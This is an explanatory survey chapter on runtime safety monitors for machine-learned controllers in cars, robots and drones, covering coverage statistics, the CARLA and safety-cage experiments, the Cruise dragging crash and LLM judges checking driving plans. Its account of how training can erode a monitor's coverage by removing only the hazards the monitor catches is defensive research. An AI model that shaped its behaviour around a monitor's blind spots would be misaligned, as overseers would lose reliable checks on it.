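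A controller that creates one hazard per million kilometres has to drive 300 million kilometres to create 300, which is the distance the testers wanted to avoid. They therefore have to take the hazards from somewhere else, such as a test track, a simulator or an earlier and worse version of the controller. This shortcut works only if the monitor handles the new controller's hazards as well as it handled the ones in the test.

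Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call the shortcut "illusory". A better controller may create fewer hazards, but those that remain may be the ones the monitor can't handle.

### Why coverage depends on the controller

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed programs whose output goes through a separate checker. Suppose a program calculates sines, and the checker raises an alarm whenever the result is above 1. The checker catches every error if the program's only wrong result is 1.2, but none if its only mistake is returning 0.3 when the answer is 0.5. Its coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the program's mistakes, so it makes no sense to quote a coverage for the checker alone.

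The same is true of a car. If the controller creates hazards of type i at a rate hᵢ, and the monitor stops a share cᵢ of them, the overall coverage is a weighted average:

coverage = (h₁·c₁ + h₂·c₂ + …) / (h₁ + h₂ + …).

The controller determines the weights. As an illustration, suppose the monitor prevents 99.9% of collisions with stationary cars but only 50% of those with pedestrians who step out from behind a van. Three versions of a controller create these hazards per million kilometres:

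| Version | Stationary cars | Pedestrians | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 99.4% | 0.60 |
| First update | 9 | 1 | 94.9% | 0.51 |
| Second update | 9 | 2 | 90.8% | 1.01 |

The first update removes 90% of the hazards but only 15% of the accidents, because the monitor was already stopping nearly all the hazards that disappeared. The second update creates 89% fewer hazards than the original controller, but the car has more accidents. A tester who assumed that coverage was still 99.4% would expect 0.07 accidents per million kilometres, about a fifteenth of the true figure.

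According to Popov and Strigini, an update can't make the whole system worse if the new version correctly handles every case that the old version did, and some cases that the old version did not. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it changes weights that affect the network's behaviour in many situations at once.

Testing the monitor under many conditions doesn't solve the problem if the testers then take a simple average. Let θ be the probability that the controller fails in a given situation and C the monitor's coverage there. Averaged over the situations that the car meets,

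accident probability = mean(θ) × (1 − mean(C)) − covariance(θ, C).

The covariance is negative if the monitor is weakest where the controller fails most often. Suppose half of the situations occur in clear air, where the controller fails in 0.1% of them and the monitor stops 99% of the failures. The other half occur in fog, where the controller fails in 0.9% of them and the monitor stops 59% of the failures. The mean failure probability is 0.5% and the mean coverage is 79%, so multiplying 0.5% by the remaining 21% gives an accident probability of 0.105%. The true probability is 0.185%. With a positive covariance, the product would be too high. Popov and Strigini point out that testers usually don't know the sign of the covariance, so they can't treat the product as a cautious estimate.

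Engineers often test a checker by creating failures on purpose, a method known as fault injection. Popov and Strigini consider this reliable for some physical faults. If cosmic rays occasionally disturb a computer, engineers can expose it to a stronger beam with the same mix of radiation, which makes the faults more frequent but should not change their kind. Inserted design faults, however, may have nothing in common with those already in the program. By the same reasoning, a monitor that stops the car whenever testers black out the controller's camera may still fail when the controller misjudges a cyclist's path. Fault injection can still reveal flaws in the monitor, but the resulting coverage figure applies only to the inserted faults.

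### A simulated car that became less safe

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in the driving simulator CARLA. One network did all the driving, from perception to control. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving rewards for good results. The monitor used no machine learning. It had its own simulated lidar, compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked when the gap became too small.

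The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. Normal traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each scenario ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the same driving commands with the monitor switched on. The monitor could apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms but did not trigger the brakes, because braking would have changed the rest of the trip and the original hazard might never have occurred. The researchers therefore knew exactly which crash the monitor had to prevent. The method also kept the monitor from causing an accident,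 for example by braking in front of another car, so the results overstate the monitor's benefit.

The fifth version was the safest when it drove alone, and the second version came next. With the monitor, their order reversed at every level of traffic:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
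| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.1725 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the extra training reduced the controller's own crashes by 26%, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. This happened because the training reduced only the crashes that the monitor could already prevent, from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

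Terrosi and colleagues don't break these crashes down by type, so the reason for the increase is unclear. The fifth version may have made stranger mistakes, or it may have driven faster and left the monitor less room to brake.

A tester who measured coverage with the second version and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, 39% below the actual average of 0.174. The crash rate rose 13% between the two versions, but the tester would have reported a 31% fall.

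More training did not always have this effect. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first, third and fourth at every level of traffic. The version that was safer alone crashed more often with the monitor in only six of the 40 possible comparisons between two versions in the same traffic. Some of those six differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that improving a controller can make a monitored car less safe. It covers one monitor and one course of training, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Even the best version of the simulated car, with the monitor, crashed about once every eight kilometres, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in a car that goes millions of kilometres between accidents. Terrosi and colleagues make the same reservation. They conclude that a safety argument cannot assume the effect is rare or impossible, and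 one clear counterexample is enough to support that.

The controller also affected the false alarm rate. In the two settings with extra vehicles, the monitor raised an alert in 0.4% of harmless simulation steps with the first version of the controller and 0.8% with the fifth. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is an average of one alert every 12 or 13 seconds. A real car could not brake that often. Its developers would have to make the monitor less sensitive, which would probably reduce the coverage further.

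### Training the controller with a safety cage

Developers can also use the monitor's interventions to teach the controller. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained networks to follow another car on a simulated motorway by imitating the simulator's built-in driver. They then added two safety cages, one based on headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed) and the other on time to collision. Each cage's braking command increases as its value falls, and the car applies the strongest command from the network or either cage.

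One network was deliberately too small, with ten neurons in its single hidden layer. Its training data contained no emergency braking, but in the tests the car ahead braked hard about once an hour. The small network crashed six times in ten hours without the cages and never in ten hours with them. The cages overrode it for 360 control steps, or 14.4 seconds in total. A larger network drove for ten hours without needing the cages.

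This result is encouraging, but six crashes are too few to estimate coverage precisely. Even if the cages faced the same six hazards and stopped them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their coverage is above 61%.

Kuutti and colleagues then retrained the small network, using the cages' interventions as examples of correct braking. In another ten hours of driving, the cages intervened in 198 steps, down from 360, and the smallest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds. The retrained network seems to have driven more safely. But they did not test it without the cages, so they could not calculate how many crashes it would have caused or what share of them the cages prevented.

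Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, also kept the cages on during training. The network received the largest reward for keeping a headway of two seconds and lost 0.1 points for each time step in which it breached a cage. The headway cage required 20% of full braking at 1.6 seconds, 50% at one second and 100% at half a second. The time-to-collision cage began braking at 2.5 seconds and required full braking at one second.

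The large network in this study collided 30 times during training without the cages and never with them. After training, the researchers switched the cages off and gave each network 120 test drives of up to five minutes:

| Network | Cages during training | Collisions in 120 drives | Smallest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No | 0 | 1.53 s |
| Large | Yes | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Small | No | 120 | 0 s |
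| Small | Yes | 0 | 0.79 s |

They also trained the car ahead to provoke collisions. The small network trained with the cages still avoided a crash, although the gap to the car ahead became much smaller at lower speeds. The small network trained without the cages kept crashing.

These tests are good evidence that a cage can help a network learn to drive safely on its own. They do not show whether the cages would protect a trained network as well as they protected an untrained one. The cages were off during the tests, so the researchers could not measure coverage, and the networks trained with cages had no crashes for a cage to prevent.

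Coverage could plausibly fall as the network learns, because the network loses points only when a cage reacts and so learns to avoid the situations that the cages recognise. If a cage's sensor misses a dark car, the network gets no penalty for approaching it until the two cars collide. Training could therefore remove the hazards that the cages can stop and leave those they miss.

In the extreme case, training removes a share r of the hazards that the monitor would have stopped and none of the others. If the original coverage was c, it becomes

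new coverage = c·(1 − r) / (1 − c·r).

Suppose a safety cage catches 99% of the hazards a controller creates (c = 99%), and training then removes 90% of those hazards (r = 90%) but none of the ones the cage misses. The controller now creates 89% fewer hazards, but the cage catches only 91% of them, and the accident rate stays the same. Developers who still assumed 99% coverage would expect accidents to fall by 89%.

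The cages in these studies could not prevent a collision with a stationary car at 40 m/s, the highest speed the car ahead could reach. The tests could not reveal this weakness because the car ahead never drove slower than 12 m/s. A following car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 100 m to stop from 40 m/s, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds without braking. The cage only begins to brake when the stationary car is 2.5 seconds away, and very gently at first. If a later version of the network handled ordinary traffic perfectly but sometimes missed stationary cars on a fast road, the cages' coverage could be close to zero.

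Terrosi and colleagues list the effect of training on a monitor's alerts as a question for future research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with AI systems far more general than driving networks. It recommends using different techniques for monitoring and training, because the monitor has to catch the failures that training did not remove. It accepts that pressure during development can make a monitor less useful, but expects this effect to be minor and the safety benefits to outweigh it. That expectation needs testing for a simple monitor with known blind spots.

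*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, which used a monitor's data to repair a robot arm. One network controls the arm by turning images and instructions into movements, and a second estimates the arm's safety margin, much like the function h in a safety filter. When the evidence shows that this estimate no longer holds, the monitor raises an alarm, and the arm stops and locks its joints. Without the monitor, the arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults.

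The researchers can then retrain the controller, the margin estimate or both on the recorded runs. After this update, the arm left the safe region in only one of the faulty runs, and the number of completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. The monitor no longer raised any alarms. If that includes the faulty runs, it missed the one unsafe run. The comparison used the same starting positions before and after the update, so it is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform from new ones.

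### A monitor that may be perfect

Testers may multiply probabilities in one case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could credibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The second system does much less, needs no software, and is simple enough that its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

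Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the second system is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails and the second system is imperfect.
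2. As a precaution, assume that an imperfect second system fails every time the main one does.
3. The second system either has a design fault or it doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. A failure of the main system on one demand therefore doesn't change p_B.
4. The probability that both fail is at most p_A × p_B.

The third step would not work with two ordinary failure probabilities, because the covariance problem would arise again. If the main system fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, so the second system is more likely to fail on it too.

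For a monitor that watches a controller continuously, the result becomes

accident rate ≤ M + F_A × p_B,

where F_A is the controller's hazard rate and M is the rate of accidents caused by anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. If the controller creates one hazard per million kilometres, p_B is 1% and M is negligible, the limit is 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, as in the multiplication argument.

The 1% means something different here, which matters when the controller learns. A monitor's 99% coverage applies to one controller's hazards, whereas a perfect monitor stops the hazards of every controller. Retraining therefore leaves p_B unchanged, and testers need to measure only the new hazard rate. Winther and Fredriksen's claim that it does not really matter whether the AI keeps learning is closest to true for this kind of monitor.

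But p_B is a judgement based on formal proofs, testing and the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand credible, but admit that nobody has experience estimating them. The limit of 10⁻⁸ is also an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% probability that the monitor is perfect and a 1% probability that it has a flaw shared by every car in the fleet. If it has the flaw, retraining could produce a controller that triggers it far more often.

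Assessors' doubts about the two systems may also be connected. If the main system fails in a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the second system less too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C of a common cause. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the probability of failure is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C. Another method is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", so assessors who are 95% confident in one figure and 90% confident in the other can be at least 85% confident in the product. By the same rule, the two 95% claims in the multiplication argument would justify only 90% confidence in the accident rate, even if coverage never changed.

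In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" system, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

A monitor that misses even one hazard is not perfect. The monitor in the CARLA experiment missed at least 24% of crashes, so its p_B is 1 and the limit is no better than the controller's own hazard rate. The 32-line program that checks lidar certificates is a much better candidate for perfection, as is a program that only compares the gap with the stopping distance.

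Even then, only the program can be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between what a monitor checks and the real danger varies from case to case, so they count it as a matter of reliability. Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in May 1997. A monitor on board was specified to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and so a sign of faulty data. That specification was wrong for this situation, because the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

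A car's monitor can fail in the same way. Its program may compare the gap with the stopping distance correctly every time, while the lidar receives no reflection from a black car or the road is icier than the formula assumes. If q is the share of hazards in which the sensing or the road defeats a perfect program, then

accident rate ≤ F_A × (p_B + q).

Retraining does not change p_B, but it can change q. A new controller that drives faster in the rain will encounter more hazards on wet roads. If p_B is one in ten thousand and q is one in a hundred, q accounts for almost the whole limit, and testers have to measure it again with the current controller. A formal proof of the program therefore removes only a small part of the testing.

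### Retesting after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, also calls for release tests that exercise the updated controller with its monitor, filter and fallback. It adds that better task performance alone doesn't establish safety. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, including one for the combined performance of a learned sensor and its monitor and another for changes over time.

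Without the shortcut, the fleet of 1,000 cars would need to drive for 1,000 days without an accident to support a rate of 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre for each version of the controller. A company that updated its controller every month would have updated it more than 30 times by the time it finished testing the first version.

Simulation can reduce the amount of test driving needed. Developers can keep a library of past hazards and run each new version through it, with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. This is a good way to check whether an update has brought back an old problem, but it can't reveal a new kind of mistake, because nobody has recorded the situations that trigger it. Developers also need many new scenarios and a simulator that reproduces the weaknesses of the real sensors.

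It helps to record more than coverage. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures, all of which depend on the controller and the monitor together:

- *Safety gain* is the improvement that the monitor brings.
- *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains with the monitor in place.
- *Availability cost* is the useful operation lost to its interventions.

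For the CARLA car with twice the vehicles, the safety gain, measured in crashes per kilometre, fell from 0.52 to 0.31 between the second and fifth versions, while the residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20. The residual hazard matters more when deciding whether to release the fifth version, since a falling safety gain can be a good sign if it falls only because the controller no longer needs help.

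Developers who can't retest everything could use the monitor's lowest coverage for any type of hazard instead of its average. In the example with stationary cars and pedestrians, the lowest coverage is 50%. The second update creates 11 hazards per million kilometres, so this method gives an upper limit of 5.5 accidents per million kilometres. The true figure is about one; the limit is much higher because it assumes the monitor stops only half of the hazards. If the mix of hazards changes, the limit remains valid and developers only need to remeasure the total hazard rate. The limit fails if the new controller creates a type of hazard that isn't on the list, or if the hazards within one type become harder to stop.

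Changes to the car can invalidate the protection too, even if the controller stays the same. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports simulations in which a vehicle's mass and brake force changed but its shield still used the old values. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes the shield then intervened more often because it had to allow for a longer braking distance. When the controller was also retrained, its performance improved in some configurations but changed little in others.

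A load that increases a delivery van's mass by 25% reduces its deceleration to 80% of the value the monitor assumes. By the impact-speed formula, a van that brakes at the last moment the monitor calculates to be safe then hits a stationary obstacle at 45% of its original speed. Developers can correct this by adding a load sensor and changing one number in the formula. They can't correct for a retrained network in a similar way, because they don't know in advance which of its mistakes have changed.

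## Failures that an emergency brake does not contain

Even with perfect sensors, an emergency brake would not stop a controller from turning the wrong way onto an empty motorway. Its coverage of such hazards is zero for every version of the controller.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can. If a monitor takes control, the fallback controller has to keep flying the aircraft until it can land, so the safe region depends on where the runways are. Suppose a light aircraft loses its engine at 1,500 m. It glides 10 m forward for every metre of height it loses, and it needs the last 300 m of height for the approach. In still air, it can reach a runway 12 km away. At an airspeed of 35 m/s, a headwind of 10 m/s reduces this distance to 8.6 km.

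A monitor could check in every cycle that a runway is within gliding range. It would need the height, the wind and a stored map of runways and terrain, all of which engineers can supply. The fallback controller is harder to build because it has to fly an approach and land, whereas the F-16's automatic recovery only has to pull up.

A car also must not stop in some places, such as a level crossing. Suppose it brakes for a paper bag there and comes to a standstill. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 m to stop, so the car has to get out of the way. A 4.5 m car must travel 14.5 m to clear a 10 m crossing, which takes 5.4 seconds from a standstill if it accelerates at 1 m/s². That may be enough time if the car can move off by itself, but in the parcel-delivery system that Aniculaesei and colleagues described, a human has to release the brakes first.

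A monitor with a map of level crossings could stop the car before the rails unless there is room for the whole car on the far side. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the monitor has to decide 16 m before the stop line. Once the car is on the rails, the monitor should let it drive over a paper bag but still brake for a person. A lidar check that only detects solid objects can't tell the bag from the person.

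### Walking robots

Safety systems for industrial robots usually stop the joints with brakes. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university's project page, explains that a humanoid robot would then become a standing pendulum and fall over. For a rigid robot with its centre of mass 1 m above its feet, a lean of θ₀ grows roughly as

θ = θ₀·cosh(3.13·t),

with t in seconds. A lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds.

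Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, had a safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication failed. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

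The balancing software must work during the stop, so engineers have to verify it as part of the protective action. If a learned controller does the balancing, the monitor relies on the component it is supposed to guard against. Designers can avoid this with a separate, verified balancing controller that takes over and lowers the robot into a position where it can rest without power. The monitor would then need data on the joint angles, the forces on the feet and whether anyone is close enough for the robot to fall on.

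The international standard for these machines, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a draft. In June 2026, it was at the committee stage, with a consultation under way. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion in mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home.

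### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along the road while trying to reach a safe state. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

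| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.8 s | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan suggest a collision | Rising |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 30 km/h |
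| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops with her underneath | 0 km/h |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 km/h |

The investigators found that the car would have avoided the first impact with her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 6.7 m, almost exactly the distance available. If a separate brake with those values had reacted to any object in the lane, the car would have hit her at about 5 km/h or not at all.

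Such a brake could not have prevented the second phase, because the woman was by then under the car rather than in front of it, and the car's body blocked the lidar's view of her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay where it was after others. The software had classified this crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. It could have gone on for up to 30 m, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car. The software never detected that someone was trapped, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

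Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors described in the technical report. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the vehicle had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name is too strong, since the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a traffic lane, but getting there can be the most dangerous part.

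A simple monitor could have prevented the dragging by holding the brakes and cutting the motor after any impact until a human allowed the car to move. It would need an impact sensor, but it wouldn't have to identify who or what the car had hit. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it had already started to pull over, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. Koopman recommends such a wait, and says the car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is known, including anyone under it.

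The rule leaves more cars standing in traffic. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. The rule also needs exceptions, for example when a collision leaves the car on a level crossing.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 16 to 160 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would take two to 18 months to cover that distance, so road testing could easily have missed the fault.

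### Wrong direction on a clear road

When a car enters a motorway in the wrong direction, the road ahead may be clear for kilometres. Suppose its lidar detects an oncoming car at its maximum range of 75 m, with both cars travelling at 100 km/h. Even if both brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of only 0.3 seconds, each is still travelling at 63 km/h when they collide. A monitor can prevent this only by detecting the mistake at the slip road. It would need a map with the permitted direction of each lane, and a position accurate enough to distinguish one carriageway from the other.

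Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Scene Narration* that monitors based on distance and speed are not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or an imagined object. They tested a direction monitor on LMDrive, a driving model that receives text instructions along with its sensor data. When the navigation system ordered a turn at an upcoming junction, the monitor checked that the end of the planned path lay at least 20 degrees to that side. A second rule checked whether the car was stuck. Neither rule triggered in 96 simulated route runs. Calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the direction errors that occurred.

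The monitor still affected the driving when it raised no alarm, because its software limited the steering at all times. Li and colleagues had also given the model better descriptions of the scene, which led it to steer around hazards earlier and more sharply, but the limit cut these manoeuvres short. The average driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 40.5 to 35.7.

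In a separate test, a monitor that braked whenever the time to collision was below two seconds lowered the score by 32%, from 32.5 to 22.0. The car kept stopping and restarting, and the simulator ended some routes because the car was blocked. A fixed threshold brakes too early at low speeds, so the result is weak evidence about how a good distance monitor would perform. However, even a perfect distance monitor could not have determined which way the car should turn.

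### Plans that contradict their explanations

Some driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, so a monitor can compare the two. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the NVIDIA family that also supplies the AI driving stack in the Mercedes CLA. At each step, the model writes a sentence such as "Turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right" and plans the next 6.4 seconds.

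Human annotators first checked 150 explanations against the scene. They rejected 50, usually because the text described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their explanations.

Comparing text with a path can be difficult when the road curves. In one case the model's text described moving left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved right, and the car did move left relative to the lane. Yu and colleagues gave their best monitor the path's position within the lane, taken from a detailed map. A language model then scored how well the text and path agreed. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged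 four of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, it found 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

They also measured how well the monitors detected unsafe paths, both in the 100 cases and in 15 others that they had picked from hazardous scenes:

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | Safe paths flagged, of 91 | Unsafe paths flagged in hazardous scenes, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
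| Unfamiliar camera image (better of two versions on the 9) | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Fixed rules comparing text and path | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without lane position | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The distance-based baseline, in the first row, missed more than half of the unsafe paths and raised more false alarms than the Opus monitor. With only nine unsafe paths, the difference between seven and four could be due to chance, and Yu and colleagues describe their baselines as simple reference points. The results for the hazardous scenes show the same pattern. But the monitor can't be expected to catch an unsafe path that matches its explanation, as five of those 15 did.

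The results also depend on the annotators having first removed the bad explanations. Of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 cases, eight came with explanations that the annotators had rejected. A monitor in a car would have to detect such explanations itself, and quickly, because the model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev, which outputs a score without writing text, took about that long. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another judge, typically took 3.75 seconds.

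This kind of monitor uses more information about the meaning of a manoeuvre than a distance check does, but it relies on an unverified learned model, and half of its evidence comes from the controller. If the controller misreads a sign, then describes and follows a plan based on that mistake, the text and path agree despite the error.

### Safe steps, failed journey

A drone with enough battery for 20 minutes flies away from its base at an airspeed of 10 m/s, with a 5 m/s wind behind it. It travels at 15 m/s on the way out but only 5 m/s on the way back, so it has to turn around within five minutes to get home. If it is still flying away at six minutes, it can no longer get back, even though it is flying normally with 14 minutes of battery left, nothing is nearby, and no single command was dangerous.

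Engineers can treat this as another safe region, defined by

remaining battery time − time needed to reach a landing place ≥ 0.

The monitor then needs data on the battery level, the wind and the landing places. Adding such variables is easy when a journey has only one limit, but it may have several.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor for simulated highway trips with three such requirements. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a budget. They then made the planner issue faulty commands that would make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of the budget. Before each command took effect, the monitor predicted its effects several steps ahead. If it predicted that the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission, it rejected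 the command, and a fallback controller slowed the car and followed the lane.

Each method faced 108 runs with faults:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, checked only in the present | 44% | 41% | 29% |
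| Mission rules and driving safety, checked ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The driving-safety monitors have zeros because, by design, they were not given the checkpoints or the budget. The monitor in the fourth row detected many of the faults but completed no more missions than having no monitor, because it often reacted too late to save the mission. Looking further ahead raised success from 52% for one step to 72% for four, but helped very little after that. A smaller test with a learned controller gave a similar result. The controller completed 28% of its missions alone and 75% with the mission monitor, in 36 runs each.

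The fallback was the main weakness. It had taken over in all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and 24 of those runs ended in a driving-safety failure. Detection was late or missing in only nine. Slowing down is also a poor response when time is running out. A monitor for whole journeys therefore needs both an exact statement of the mission and a fallback that can plan another route. The researchers wrote that statement themselves for a simple simulated road. A delivery company would have to decide whether a missed stop, a closed street or a late arrival justifies taking control from the driver.

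### Missing actions and slow harm

An emergency brake responds to what the car is doing, so it does not respond when the controller fails to do something it should have done. After the San Francisco crash, a bystander's call alerted the emergency services within two minutes, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called them.

A monitor can cover an omission if someone can write the missing action as a rule with a trigger and a deadline, such as "after an impact, call for help within ten seconds". Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include a similar function, eCall, which dials the emergency number after a serious crash. Its trigger would need adjusting for robotaxis, because hitting a pedestrian may not set off the airbags.

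Other omissions are harder to specify. The Cruise car sped up from 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action for pedestrians in a crosswalk, so a monitor that could recognise pedestrians and crosswalks could at least forbid acceleration there. To slow down because the Nissan was about to hit her, the monitor would also have to predict collisions between other road users, which the car's own software did not do.

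Slow accumulation defeats a monitor that checks each command separately. Suppose a pump gives a patient 5 mg of a drug per hour, well within its limit, and more than 120 mg in the body is harmful. If the body removes half of the drug every T hours, the amount levels off at

amount = 5·T / ln 2.

With T = 12, that is 87 mg, which is safe. In a patient whose kidneys work half as fast, T is 24 and the amount rises toward 173 mg. It passes 120 mg after about 41 hours, although every command was identical and permitted. A monitor that kept a running estimate could stop the pump, but only if it had this patient's T or regular blood test results. The budget faults in Tsai and Hariri's experiment are a simpler version of the same problem, because the monitor could read the remaining budget directly.

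### From safety bags to guaranteed safe AI

Each of these cases adds to the information a monitor needs. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) sorts these requirements into seven checks that a system should make before a learned model's command moves a machine. They cover the purpose of the action, the reliability of the sensor data, physical feasibility, local rules, timing, the fallback and the record kept for investigators. Its author, who heads a company called STATE16, found no line of research that supplies all seven. Even a system that had them all would reject almost 7% of good commands if each check wrongly rejected 1% and the errors were independent.

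A more ambitious proposal applies the idea of bounded behaviour to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
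- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model is the equation for stopping distance, its specification is that the gap stays above zero, and a theorem prover can serve as the verifier.

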